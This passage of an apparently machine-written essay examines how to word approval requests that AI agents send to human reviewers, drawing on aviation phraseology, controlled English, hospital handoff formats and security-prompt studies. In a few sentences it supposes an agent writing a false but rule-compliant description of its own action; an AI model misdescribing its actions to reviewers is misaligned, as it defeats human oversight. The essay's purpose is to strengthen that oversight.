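Route changes add another step, because the crew must load the new route into the flight computer. In December 2024, controllers at Gander, in Canada, began sending amended Atlantic routes by data link. According to OPSGROUP's *NAT CPDLC Route Uplinks Crew Confusion and Errors*, one aim was to reduce readback and hearback errors, but crews were soon confused about how to handle the new messages. In OPSGROUP's summary, the FAA advises crews to load the route, verify that it matches the clearance, and only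 then confirm it.

### Testing the words of an approval request

"Adjust vertical speed, adjust" was a correction to an earlier standard phrase, and it failed in a way that a simple test could have revealed. Developers of approval requests can easily run such tests. For example, the controlled English version of the `rsync` request began with an offer to copy "all new and changed files" to the server. A tester could show people that request and ask what will happen to a page that a colleague edited directly on the server yesterday. The command will overwrite it with the older copy from the laptop. Anyone who expects the newer page to survive has misread the request, even though its wording follows all the rules of controlled English.

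Unlike the tests with pilots, tests of request formats would have to include both harmful and harmless requests, and should ask people to predict an action's result as well as decide whether to approve it. A good collision alert gets pilots to obey quickly, because the instruction is nearly always right. But a reviewer has to refuse some requests, and wording that speeds up every answer could lead to more approvals of harmful actions.

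Designers would also need to keep monitoring reviewers' responses after release. Airlines could detect wrong-way responses that pilots had not noticed, because flight recorders capture both the advisory and the maneuver. Agent software can log the request, the answer and the command's effects, but not what the reviewer believed would happen. Designers may come closest to detecting misunderstandings by looking for approvals that people soon try to reverse, such as a deletion followed within minutes by an attempt to restore the files.

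## Controlled English in maintenance manuals and formal statements

Standards bodies could write collision alerts and data link templates in advance because pilots need only a limited set of messages. Agents run commands that nobody has listed, so their requests need a language that restricts wording but still allows new sentences. Aircraft manufacturers have written maintenance manuals in such a language since the 1980s, and computer scientists have designed stricter ones that software can translate into logic.

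### Four scales for comparing languages

*A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2014) requires a controlled natural language to be restricted, deliberately constructed from a single natural language, and still mostly understandable to ordinary speakers of that language. Esperanto doesn't qualify because it draws on several languages, and formal logic doesn't because few people can read it without training.

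Kuhn collected 100 controlled languages based on English and scored each from 1 to 5 on four scales. Precision is how fully a sentence's meaning can be determined from its text alone. Expressiveness is the range of things the language can state, and naturalness is how closely it reads like ordinary English. Simplicity depends on how many pages an exact description of the language would fill. It indicates how hard the language is to implement on a computer, which may have little to do with how hard it is for people to learn.

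Every scale has ordinary English at one end and propositional logic at the other. Propositional logic is a basic notation that joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not".

| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Simplified Technical English | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| FAA air traffic phraseology | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
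| Attempto Controlled English | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Air traffic phraseology has more than 300 fixed sentence patterns, but it scores only 2 for precision, which means software can't interpret it reliably. It scores 1 for expressiveness because it has no general way to make statements about every member of a group. That would be a serious gap in approval requests, which can need statements such as "DELETE all files in /srv/www/ that are not in ./site/", from the `rsync` example.

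Among the 100 languages, the more precise ones tend to be less expressive (a correlation of −0.66) and less natural (−0.67). A few score well on both precision and expressiveness, but they are hard to read. Formalized-English, for example, scores 5 for precision and 4 for expressiveness, and includes phrases such as "[bird with chrc a good health] can be agent of a flight".

The nearest precedent for agents' requests may be Standard Language, which Ford began developing in 1990 for its assembly instructions. Each sentence is a command that starts with the main verb, as in "OBTAIN ENGINE BLOCK HEATER ASSEMBLY FROM STOCK". It scores 3 for precision, which is enough for software to work out which parts a job needs and how long it should take. It scores only 1 for expressiveness, but assembly instructions don't need much.

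### The rules of Simplified Technical English

In 1979 European airlines asked manufacturers for a common way of writing manuals. The resulting standard is ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English, which is maintained by a group called STEMG. According to STEMG's *About ASD-STE100*, 80% of the airlines behind the request came from countries where English was not the main language. The first version appeared in 1986. The current one, Issue 9 of January 2025, has 53 writing rules and a dictionary that lists about 900 approved words and about 1,200 words to avoid, with suggested replacements.

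An approved word usually has one meaning and one part of speech. STEMG's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of "fall", which means to move down under gravity, so writers have to say that a pressure "decreases". "About" means "concerned with", so writers have to use "approximately" when they mean "roughly". "Check" is only a noun, so they have to write "do a check". The standard also picks one word from each group of synonyms. TechScribe's *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English* explains that writers can use "make sure" but not "verify", "confirm" or "ensure".

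Other rules apply to whole sentences. *Term checker rules for ASD-STE100 issue 9* lists a maximum of 20 words and one instruction per sentence. Writers can't drop words to meet the limit. Instructions take the command form and start with any condition the reader must know first. Most words ending in "-ing" are not allowed.

Here is an invented instruction that breaks several of these rules:

> Replace the seal and test the valve if leaking.

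A mechanic can't tell whether "leaking" refers to the seal or the valve, or whether to replace the seal when nothing leaks. The sentence contains two instructions, puts the condition last and uses "test" as a verb, although the dictionary approves it only as a noun. One way to rewrite it is:

> 1. If there is a leak in the valve, replace the seal.
> 2. Do a test of the valve.

Another is:

> 1. Replace the seal.
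> 2. If there is a leak in the valve, do a test of the valve.

Both versions follow the rules, but a mechanic whose valve is in good condition would keep the old seal under the first and replace it under the second. The rules forced the writer to choose one meaning, but only someone who knows the valve can tell whether it is the right one.

The dictionary also leaves out each industry's specialized vocabulary. Companies add their own "technical nouns" and "technical verbs", following rules about which terms qualify. For an AI agent, the additions would probably include "overwrite", "deploy" and "revoke". So a developer who adopted the standard would still have to define many of the words that matter most to a reviewer.

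### From a sentence to logic

Simplified Technical English is meant for human readers, while Attempto Controlled English is also meant for computers. Attempto was first presented in 1996 as a language for software specifications. A program translates each of its sentences into first-order logic, a notation for statements about objects, their properties and the relations between them.

Gao (2019), in *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning*, works through the sentence "A bird eats a little worm." The words "a bird" introduce an object, which the program labels A. "A little worm" introduces a second object, B, and the property of being little. "Eats" introduces an event, C, in which A eats B. Slightly simplified, the translation is that there exist an A, a B and a C such that

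bird(A) ∧ worm(B) ∧ little(B) ∧ eat(C, A, B),

where ∧ means "and".

Because the event has its own label, the program can attach details to it. This matters for an ambiguous sentence such as "A customer enters a card with a code." In ordinary English, the customer might use the code to enter the card, or the code might be on the card. Attempto has a fixed rule that a phrase beginning with a preposition belongs to the verb. The translation therefore includes the following, where A is the customer, B the card, C the act of entering and D the code:

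enter(C, A, B) ∧ with(C, D).

The code goes with the verb "enters". To say that the card has the code, an author has to write "A customer enters a card that has a code", because a clause beginning with "that" always modifies the noun just before it.

The rule removes the ambiguity for the software, but a human reader may not know it. Suppose a request said, "An agent deletes every file with a script." In Attempto, this means that the agent uses a script to delete every file. A reviewer could easily think the agent will delete only files that contain a script, and approve a far larger deletion than they intended. Attempto's software can show writers a paraphrase of how it interpreted their sentence. Showing reviewers the paraphrase too would help.

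Even a sentence with only one logical meaning can mislead. In logic, "The command deletes some files" is true if it deletes all of them. People usually take "some" to mean "not all", an inference that linguists call a conversational implicature. Gao notes that few controlled languages handle such inferences or unstated default assumptions, and proposes extensions to cover them. For approval requests, it would be easier to ban "some" and require a number.

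Giving reviewers a formal notation instead would make requests more precise but harder to understand. Kuhn compares the controlled languages with Manchester OWL syntax, a notation for describing categories. It defines a pizza without fish as "Pizza and not (hasTopping some FishTopping)". The notation scores 5 for precision and 2 for naturalness, while Attempto scores 4 for both. By Kuhn's definition, English speakers typically can't intuitively understand a language that scores 2 for naturalness.

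### Tests on mechanics and students

Simplified English, as the maintenance standard was then called, had been in use for almost a decade before researchers tested it properly. In 1995 Shubert and colleagues gave each of 127 engineering students one of two maintenance procedures, in either Simplified English or the original wording. The students answered questions about the procedure and showed where they had found each answer. Those with the Simplified English version did better on the more complex procedure, but not on the simpler one. Non-native speakers seemed to gain more than native speakers, although the groups were too unequal in size to test the difference statistically.

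Chervak, Drury and Ouellette repeated the test with working mechanics and described it in the Federal Aviation Administration's *Phase VI Progress Report* (1996). They used four real work cards, which tell mechanics how to do a job. Boeing had written all four before it adopted Simplified English and had later revised them. The researchers prepared the original and revised versions of each card in two layouts, which made 16 documents. They gave one document to each of 175 mechanics at eight airline sites, with 19 or 20 questions to answer from it.

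| Readers | Errors, original wording | Errors, Simplified English |
|---|---|---|
| All 175 mechanics | 18% | 14% |
| 157 native English speakers | 17% | 15% |
| 18 non-native speakers | 31% | 13% |

The overall improvement is equivalent to less than one extra correct answer on a 20-question test, and in the main analysis it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.073). It came from the two difficult cards, where the error rate fell from nearly 20% to 11%. The easy cards showed no improvement.

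The easy cards had little room to improve. Their original wording averaged 8 and 13 words a sentence, well under the limit of 20, and used few passive verbs. The difficult cards averaged 17 and 19 words a sentence, and a quarter or more of their verbs were passive. Many approval requests are only a sentence or two long, so they probably resemble the easy cards. Simplified English seems more likely to help when a request has to cover several effects and conditions.

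The impressive-looking result for non-native speakers comes from only nine readers of each version. It also inflates the report's overall rise in accuracy, from 76% to 86%, because that figure gives the 18 non-native speakers as much weight as the 157 native speakers.

Larger studies of non-native speakers were less encouraging. *The use of Simplified English to improve task comprehension* (Eckert, 1997) tested 148 Mexican maintenance students, mechanics and instructors. They scored higher with Simplified English, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures* (Stewart, 1998) found a similar nonsignificant trend among 41 students from 21 countries. Weaker readers appeared to benefit more. Eckert's study should have shown a clear effect if Simplified English usually cut non-native speakers'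 errors by more than half.

Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson (2016), in *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension*, reviewed five experiments from the 1990s, including these four. Only the experiments by Shubert's and Chervak's teams found a general advantage for Simplified English, and none found that it saved time.

Comprehension tests also don't measure how well people do the work. In a later experiment, Chervak and Drury had experienced and inexperienced people perform an easy and a difficult task on a small engine. Participants made fewer errors with instructions in Simplified English than with the original ones, and the advantage did not depend on experience or difficulty. A hybrid of the two styles led to more errors than the original. This single result is a reason for caution about adopting only the convenient parts of a standard. Jahchan and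 colleagues list an earlier thesis by Chervak, also about performing a maintenance procedure, among the studies that found no significant advantage.

The mechanics' opinions would have been a poor guide to which version worked. They rated their cards on 15 scales, including ease of understanding and simplicity of the English, and the wording had no significant overall effect on any of the ratings. They preferred the familiar layout to a redesigned one, but layout made no difference to their accuracy. A developer who chose a request format by asking users which they liked could easily pick a less effective one.

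All these experiments measured whether readers could find information in a document or follow its instructions. None tested whether mechanics would refuse a dangerous step planted in a work card. Better comprehension should help a reviewer who knows what to look for, but these studies did not measure how often reviewers catch dangerous steps.

### What restriction costs

Critics of controlled languages usually object that they make some things hard to say. Basic English, published in 1930, had 850 words and only 18 verbs. The readability researcher Rudolf Flesch, whom Jahchan and colleagues quote, complained that its users would have to call a bomber a plane that drops hollow balls liable to go off noisily. A short verb list could cause a similar problem in agents' requests. If the only available verb is "remove", a reviewer can't tell whether the agent will delete a file, archive it or take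 it off a list.

Simplification can also drop part of the meaning without anyone noticing. Jahchan and colleagues discuss an example from the Plain English Campaign, which rewrites a stiff sentence about "high-quality learning environments" as one about children needing good schools. The new version is much easier to read, but it no longer covers universities, tutoring and home schooling. A request that simplified "revoke all access tokens" to "log users out" would have the same fault, since it might leave out the automated services that would stop working.

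Simplified Technical English scores 5 for expressiveness, the same as ordinary English, because its users can add terms and write almost any kind of sentence. That freedom also limits its precision score to 2. Air traffic phraseology instead lets speakers switch to ordinary English when no standard pattern fits. Agents would need a similar exception, and the display should mark it clearly because reviewers should look more closely at unusual actions.

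Messages can also be too short. In a 1976 NASA experiment that Jahchan and colleagues describe, pilots heard synthesized warnings either as two words, such as "fuel low", or as a sentence, "The fuel pressure is low." They responded about a second sooner to the sentences, even counting the extra time needed to speak them. The effect may be smaller on a screen, where reviewers don't have to make out a synthetic voice, but the result still supports the rule against dropping words to shorten a sentence.

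The second objection is that controlled languages are hard to write. STEMG concedes that its standard is not necessarily simple for writers and recommends that they have advanced English and good technical knowledge. Attempto is harder still, and Gao notes that casual users may need many attempts to produce a sentence the software will accept.

Caterpillar, the maker of construction machinery, introduced its own controlled English in 1971 so that mechanics around the world could read its manuals without translation. It dropped the language in 1982, partly because it could not enforce the rules. One rule was "Avoid long and complicated sentences", which is hard to enforce because writers can disagree about what is long. Caterpillar's next controlled language had enforceable restrictions.

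A 20-word limit is much easier to enforce, and software can flag violations. Rossetti and O'Brien (2019) asked 12 writers of health summaries about using a program that checks text against controlled-language rules, and the writers preferred having it. But text that passes a check is not necessarily easier to understand. In a related experiment with medical summaries, such a program changed some measures of readability but did not improve lay readers' comprehension.

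### Letting a model do the writing

Language models have probably removed most of the work of writing controlled English. A model can draft a request, and a separate program can count the words, look up the verbs and return the draft for revision until it complies. Repeated revisions that might frustrate a technical writer are no problem for a model, though each one adds a delay.

STEMG's *Tools for STE* is more skeptical. It warns that no language checking tool will write Simplified Technical English or convert ordinary text into it, and that the accuracy of AI-based tools can vary. This now looks too pessimistic about what software can write. Its warning about meaning is harder to dismiss, because a checker can't determine whether a text makes sense. In the valve example, a model could write either version in perfect Simplified Technical English, and no checker would flag the wrong one.

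Agents often describe their own actions, and a false description can follow every rule. When the rules are easy to follow, reviewers can no longer take careful wording as a sign that somebody thought carefully about the content.

One alternative is to have the harness word the request instead of the agent. Kuhn describes Drafter-II, in which users start from an incomplete sentence, such as "Schedule this event by applying this method", and choose what to put in each gap instead of typing. The software records these choices, so it always has a record of what the sentence means. A harness could build a request such as "DELETE 212 files from /srv/www/" in the same way, taking the verb from the type of tool call and the file names and counts from its own records.

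When the agent has to write the sentence, a language as precise as Attempto would let software check the sentence's meaning as well as its style. A program could translate "The command deletes at most 10 files" into logic and compare it with a list of the files the command would delete. This would extend Zhu and Wang's comparison of declared and actual numbers from form fields to whole sentences. Attempto's reasoning software can also detect contradictions within a text, for example between "The command deletes no file" and a later sentence about deleting a log. But a false description can be consistent, so the program would still need the list of files from a source other than the agent.

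## Structured handoffs in hospitals

A message can follow every rule of controlled English and still leave out the most important fact. Hospitals face this risk at every shift change, when a doctor who knows the patients hands them over to a colleague who may never have met them. Many hospitals now specify which topics the doctors must cover but leave the wording to them. Researchers have counted medical errors before and after this change, and the largest reductions come from the studies with the weakest designs.

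### The five parts of I-PASS

The best-tested format is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. Here is an invented handoff for a six-year-old boy with asthma:

| Part | What the doctors say |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | "He's a watcher." (He is in no danger now but could get worse.) |
| Patient summary | "He came in this afternoon with an asthma attack after a cold. He needed his inhaler every hour at first and now needs it every three. The plan is to stretch that to four and send him home tomorrow." |
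| Action list | "Examine him at 10 p.m. and decide whether he can wait four hours." |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | "He may get worse overnight. If he needs the inhaler more than every two hours, call the senior doctor." |
| Synthesis by receiver | "So he's improving but could slip back. I'll see him at ten, and I'll call if he can't last two hours. Has he ever been in intensive care?" |

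The incoming doctor speaks only in the last part. Suppose they ask a question and learn that the boy spent a week in intensive care last winter, which the outgoing doctor had left out of the summary. That history is a good reason to call for help early.

*Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* divides the patient summary into a summary statement, the events before admission, the course in hospital, the current assessment and the plan. Shahian notes in *I-PASS handover system* that doctors often covered the first three parts of I-PASS before the format existed, but that contingency planning and synthesis were not usual practice.

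SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) is an older and shorter format that nurses often use to phone a doctor about a patient who is getting worse. *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller, Jürgens and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. The caller reports that a man is having trouble breathing (situation) and has chronic lung disease (background). The caller hears no breath sounds on his right side and suspects a collapsed lung (assessment). The caller then asks the doctor to come now and says the man will probably need a chest tube (recommendation).

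An approval request resembles an SBAR call more than a shift handoff, because its purpose is to get a decision about one action. Basic SBAR ends with the recommendation and has no set step for the receiver's reply, though some variants add a readback.

### Fewer errors in nine hospitals

Amy Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS in nine children's units in the United States and Canada (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2014). Each hospital collected data for six months, introduced the program over the next six, then collected data for another six months at the same time of year as the first period. The researchers reviewed 10,740 admissions, 5,516 from the first period and 5,224 from the second.

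The researchers counted medical errors (preventable failures in care) and preventable adverse events (errors that harmed a patient). They also counted harm from treatment that involved no error, which better handoffs should not affect.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Nonpreventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 |

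Errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4, so the extra structure added almost no time. The rate of nonpreventable harm stayed stable, which is reassuring because a general decline in reporting would probably have lowered it too.

The error counts could be somewhat biased because the nurses who searched the records for possible errors knew whether the hospital had already introduced I-PASS. The two doctors who then classified each incident did not know, but they could judge only what the nurses had found.

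The improvement was also uneven. At one hospital, errors fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall reduction would have been about 17%. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant reduction, although handoffs had become more complete at all nine. Some of these three may have had too few patients for a real effect to reach significance, but filling in more of the fields evidently didn't guarantee fewer errors.

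The breakdown by type of error is also a little odd. Medication errors made up about half the total, and their rate hardly changed. More than a third of the decline came from the "other and multifactorial" category. Errors in taking a patient's history or examining them fell from 43 to zero, which may reflect how the reviewers sorted errors more than the effect of handoffs.

### What came with the format

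Along with the list of five headings, doctors in these hospitals were given a two-hour workshop on teamwork and handoffs, an hour of role-play, and a computer course to study alone. Senior doctors learned to observe handoffs and give feedback. Seven hospitals built the format into their electronic records, and all nine ran a campaign with a logo and posters. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these elements mattered most. The study also had no randomized control group, so other improvements at the hospitals over the same period could explain part of the result.

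An earlier study by the same team suggests that the exact headings may not matter much. In two children's wards at one hospital, the team introduced a different list called SIGNOUT?, with eight prompts, from "sick or do not resuscitate" to "any questions". They also trained the doctors, moved handoffs to a quiet room and merged separate handoffs into one. Errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions, a larger drop than in the later I-PASS study.

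The team then took I-PASS to a wider range of hospitals. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,735 residents (doctors in training) at 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals. The residents' reports of patients harmed by a bad handoff fell by 47%. The share of observed spoken handoff sessions that usually or always included all five parts rose from 20% to 66%.

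The hospitals reached that second figure after outside experts had coached them over 18 months, and about a third of the sessions still fell short. Software that blocks incomplete forms would do much better on this measure from the first day.

The 47% figure is less certain because the residents knew about the program and reported the harm themselves, and the hospitals had applied to take part. Several of the researchers also own shares in a company that trains hospitals to use I-PASS, although they designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no ties to it analyzed the data.

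### Results from randomized trials

In *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned nine medical teams at a Vancouver hospital to a handoff program and nine to their usual practice over the same period. The program taught SIGNOUT? in a 45-minute session and set a time and place for handoffs.

The trained teams handed over more patients to the night doctor than the other teams did (62.9 versus 46.9 per 1,000 patient nights). Reviewers found errors in the care of 4.8% of the patients the trained teams handed over and 4.1% of those the other teams handed over. Only 20 patients were affected in total, so the result is compatible with anything from half as many errors to nearly three times as many among the trained teams' patients. The trained teams held only about half their handoffs face to face, so many of them evidently didn't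 follow the program.

Two randomized trials of I-PASS used a stepped design, in which every unit eventually adopts the format at a randomly assigned time. Shahian reports that Jorro-Barón and colleagues tested I-PASS in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. Handoffs improved, but the rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 patient days both with and without I-PASS. The 95% interval for the change ran from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, which narrowly excludes the 30% reduction found in the nine-hospital study. Handoffs took 7.3 minutes per patient with I-PASS and 6.0 minutes without it.

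The other trial, by Parent and colleagues, covered eight intensive care units at two American hospitals. Clinicians felt that 7.2% of handoffs with I-PASS had left them unprepared, compared with 10.2% without it. Patients did not leave intensive care sooner or spend less time on ventilators.

Shahian argues that hospitals should adopt I-PASS regardless. Intensive care units are already unusually careful, and staff who know that a trial is coming may improve their handoffs before it reaches them. These are fair points, and time on a ventilator is an insensitive measure of how well doctors communicate. However, the Argentine trial measured preventable harm, like the nine-hospital study, but found no difference. Shahian also relies partly on having seen I-PASS work, which is weak evidence against a null result.

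A German trial came closest to testing the format without the campaign. *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025) describes how doctors in seven intensive care wards used a checklist on a tablet, with only brief instructions. In some periods the checklist was an extended version of SBAR with a readback. In the others it covered mostly administrative items, such as vaccination and insurance status, so the novelty of the tablet was the same throughout. Among 1,038 admissions, the trial found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions to intensive care. A better handoff could easily prevent small errors without affecting any of these outcomes.

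Most of the other evidence on SBAR is poor. Müller and colleagues found 11 studies that measured 26 patient outcomes. Eight outcomes improved significantly, and the studies reported improvement in another 11 without testing it statistically. Müller and colleagues rated nine of the studies as weak and warned that an unproven format can do harm if people believe it has solved the problem and stop working on it. A developer who adds a neat table to an approval prompt could make the same mistake.

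It is also hard to get people to use SBAR as intended. McCarthy and colleagues cite a review of 28 studies in which large improvements in correct use occurred only in classrooms, while gains on wards were small to moderate.

McCarthy and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low for SBAR and moderate for I-PASS. They would have rated the I-PASS evidence low on study design alone, but they raised the rating partly because similar methods had worked in fields such as air travel. The rating is therefore hard to use as independent support for aviation-style protocols. They also note that the evidence of better patient outcomes comes almost entirely from I-PASS's developers. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, the American government report behind their review, concludes that I-PASS "probably" improves patient outcomes and that SBAR "may".

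Published studies may make handoff protocols look better than they are. Keebler and colleagues pooled studies of these protocols and found signs that researchers were not publishing null results, according to a summary titled *patient handoff protocols* (2016).

With enough training, a required format reliably gets people to include more information in handoffs, but it is far less clear how much harm this prevents. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine targeted elements were still better after 18 months. Readmissions did not change significantly.

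### Why the receiver doesn't repeat the message

The receiver's synthesis in I-PASS is shorter than the original message and in the receiver's own words, unlike a pilot's readback. Someone with no medical training could repeat the whole handoff word for word without understanding it, but to give a synthesis, the incoming doctor has to decide what matters about the boy with asthma and say what they will do. A doctor who answered "so he's fine, and I'll look in at ten" would show they had missed the risk of a relapse.

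The synthesis also lets the receiver ask questions, which can bring out facts the sender forgot. An approval prompt with only "yes" and "no" doesn't allow questions. With the `rsync` request, the developer might ask, "Is there anything on the server that isn't on my laptop?" That question could save the customers' photographs even if the agent hadn't mentioned them.

Nobody has shown how much the synthesis contributes by itself. At the 32 hospitals, the share of observations with a very good or excellent synthesis rose from 31% to 83%, but the other parts of the handoff improved at the same time.

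An agent's reviewer could also give a synthesis, such as "This updates the website and leaves everything else on the server alone." This would be wrong about the `rsync` command. In a hospital, the outgoing doctor listens to the synthesis and corrects such mistakes, but an agent that had overlooked the photographs would accept the reviewer's sentence.

Giving a synthesis would also take time. At 2.5 minutes each, 100 approval requests would take more than four hours, so a synthesis is practical only for the few actions that could do serious damage, such as deleting a database or paying a new supplier.

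### A sender who wants to be understood

The outgoing doctor wants the incoming doctor to know everything important, and leaves things out mainly by forgetting them or assuming they are obvious. Fixed headings work well against forgetting. The studies therefore checked whether handoffs included the right information and whether patients later came to harm. They did not test whether the receiver would notice a deliberately false statement.

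An agent can also forget things, and I-PASS is a reasonable model for preventing such omissions. But its headings, like standard radio phrases, don't ensure that a description is true. An incoming doctor who doubts the summary can examine the patient and read the chart. Many reviewers could similarly open the files, but one who has to answer dozens of requests will rarely do so.

Contingency planning may be the most useful part of I-PASS to borrow. The night doctor has to remember what to do if the boy needs his inhaler too often, but a harness could enforce a similar condition stated in an agent's request, such as "If the command would delete more than 20 files, stop and ask again". This would give the reviewer some protection even if the agent's estimate of the number of files was wrong.

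## Browser warnings, install prompts and phone permissions

Security prompts usually interrupt people who are trying to do something else, such as play a game or open a web page, whereas a doctor taking over patients expects to listen to a handoff. Reviewers of agents' requests are often interrupted in the same way. Researchers have shown security prompts to thousands of people, varied the presentation and recorded what they chose.

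### A permission list that few people read

In 2011, before installing an app, Android phones listed the permissions it requested. The list was already a constrained protocol, since it drew on 134 permissions, each with a fixed label, such as "Read calendar events", under a large category heading, such as "Your personal information". Users could accept the whole list or cancel the installation.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others installing apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 observed users the researchers could classify, four looked at the permissions list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it.

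Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and 53% of answers included at least one correct option. The format may have caused some of the mistakes. Permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". When asked what it allowed, 30 people chose placing calls and 27 chose charging purchases to their credit card. A broad heading in large type could similarly mislead someone reviewing an agent's request.

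The prompts were also very common, since about 90% of apps asked for permissions. Three of the ten people who knew about the list but didn't look at it said they used to read it. One participant had worried about location tracking, but so many apps asked for it that she gradually stopped caring. Still, a fifth of the people in the laboratory study could describe a specific time when permissions had made them cancel an installation.

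### Chrome's warning changed behavior more than understanding

Browsers show a certificate warning when they can't confirm that a connection is private. The cause may be an attacker on the network, but often it is a badly configured website. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a rewrite of Chrome's warning. The old text said that the server had presented a certificate from an entity the operating system did not trust. The new text began "Your connection is not private" and said that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit cards. The rewrite lowered the warning's reading level, measured by a standard formula, from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh.

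The researchers tested the warning's wording in surveys that drew 7,537 responses. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% chose "A hacker might read your email", up from 37.7% with the old. The only other option was malware, so even with the new text people did no better than if they had guessed. Most people also overestimated what information a hacker could see, whichever text they read.

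The new design had a much larger effect than the new text. It made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to the website behind the word "Advanced". In a field trial on pre-release versions of Chrome, users heeded 30.9% of the old warnings, 32.1% of warnings with only new text, and 58.3% of warnings with both new text and the new design. After Google released the new warning to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

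An approval prompt could use the same method, with a bright "Deny" button and a hidden "Allow". However, Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings came from real attacks, so their figures combine correct refusals with mistaken ones. Turning people away from a few harmless websites may be acceptable for a browser, but the same design would block a lot of legitimate work by an agent whose requests are nearly all harmless.

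Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* analyzed more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. These warnings raise far fewer false alarms than certificate warnings, which may partly explain why users usually heed them.

### Making people look at the publisher's name

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested whether a prompt can draw users' attention to the one field that should determine their decision. They call the design features meant to do this "attractors". Some attractors only highlight the field, while others disable the risky button until the user has waited or interacted with the field, such as by moving the mouse across it or retyping it.

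The researchers paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to review three games. They secretly ran the third game's website themselves. It showed an imitation Windows prompt to install Microsoft's Silverlight software, with either "Microsoft Corporation" or "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" as the publisher. The 2,277 people who reached the prompt each saw one of 12 versions, including these five:

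| Version of the prompt | Refused "Miicr0s0ft" | Refused "Microsoft" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 37% |
| Name in yellow on black | 61% | 35% |
| Swipe the mouse across the name | 64% | 44% |
| Animated highlight and five-second wait | 69% | 40% |
| Retype the name | 68% | 40% |

Each percentage is based on 84 to 110 people. With the ordinary prompt, they refused the fake publisher barely more often than the real one. Retyping the name raised the catch rate by 29 percentage points and the false-block rate by only four. The swipe also seemed to help, but it beat the ordinary prompt by a statistically significant margin only when the researchers combined it with the animated highlight. The false-block rates are probably all too high, because some people who refused the real Silverlight may simply not have wanted it.

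Noticing the publisher's name did not always stop people from installing the fake software. Of the 31 who installed it after retyping the name, 23 could identify the name afterwards. In pilot tests, people who had spotted that the name was misspelled often said their antivirus software made them feel safe.

In a second experiment, with 573 people, a game asked for access to either a website cookie or all the files on the computer. With the ordinary prompt, 49% refused access to the files and 43% refused the cookie. With a highlight and a ten-second wait, 81% and 76% refused. Refusals rose about equally for both requests, so the longer wait seems mostly to have put people off the game. The groups that saw attention-drawing features like these had fewer than 40 people each.

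Retyping worked in the first experiment because the clue was in the name. In the `rsync` request, the clue would be in the "Deletes" entry, so retyping the folder's name would draw attention to the wrong field. Designers would have to work out in advance which field matters for each kind of action.

### After twenty identical pop-ups

Those participants saw their prompt once, whereas a reviewer may see hundreds. In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had 872 people repeatedly dismiss the same pop-up for two and a half minutes. One field showed the number of pop-ups so far, and only the "Yes" button worked. Then, without warning, the field changed to "Press the No option below to finish this study early."

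Only 14% of people with the plain pop-up pressed "No" the first time they could. They had seen more pop-ups than the people slowed down by attractors, but a group that saw only 22 did no better. The yellow-on-black highlight had worked well on first contact, but only 15% of the people who saw it pressed "No" this time. With the attractors that disabled the "Yes" button, between 43% and 73% did, and the highest rate was among people who had to retype the instruction. About a quarter of that group still did not follow it, and a few of them may have been enjoying themselves, as one participant reported.

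In a follow-up, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), in *Harder to Ignore?*, varied how many routine pop-ups people saw before the change. The two attractors that made people interact with the field, swiping and retyping, showed no decline. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated part of that study with new participants. The table gives the share of people who pressed "No" at the first opportunity:

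| Routine pop-ups first | Plain, 2014 | Swipe, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

The swipe still worked better than the plain pop-up in the replication, but repetition now appeared to reduce its effect. Twenty exposures are also few compared with the number of approval requests in a working week.

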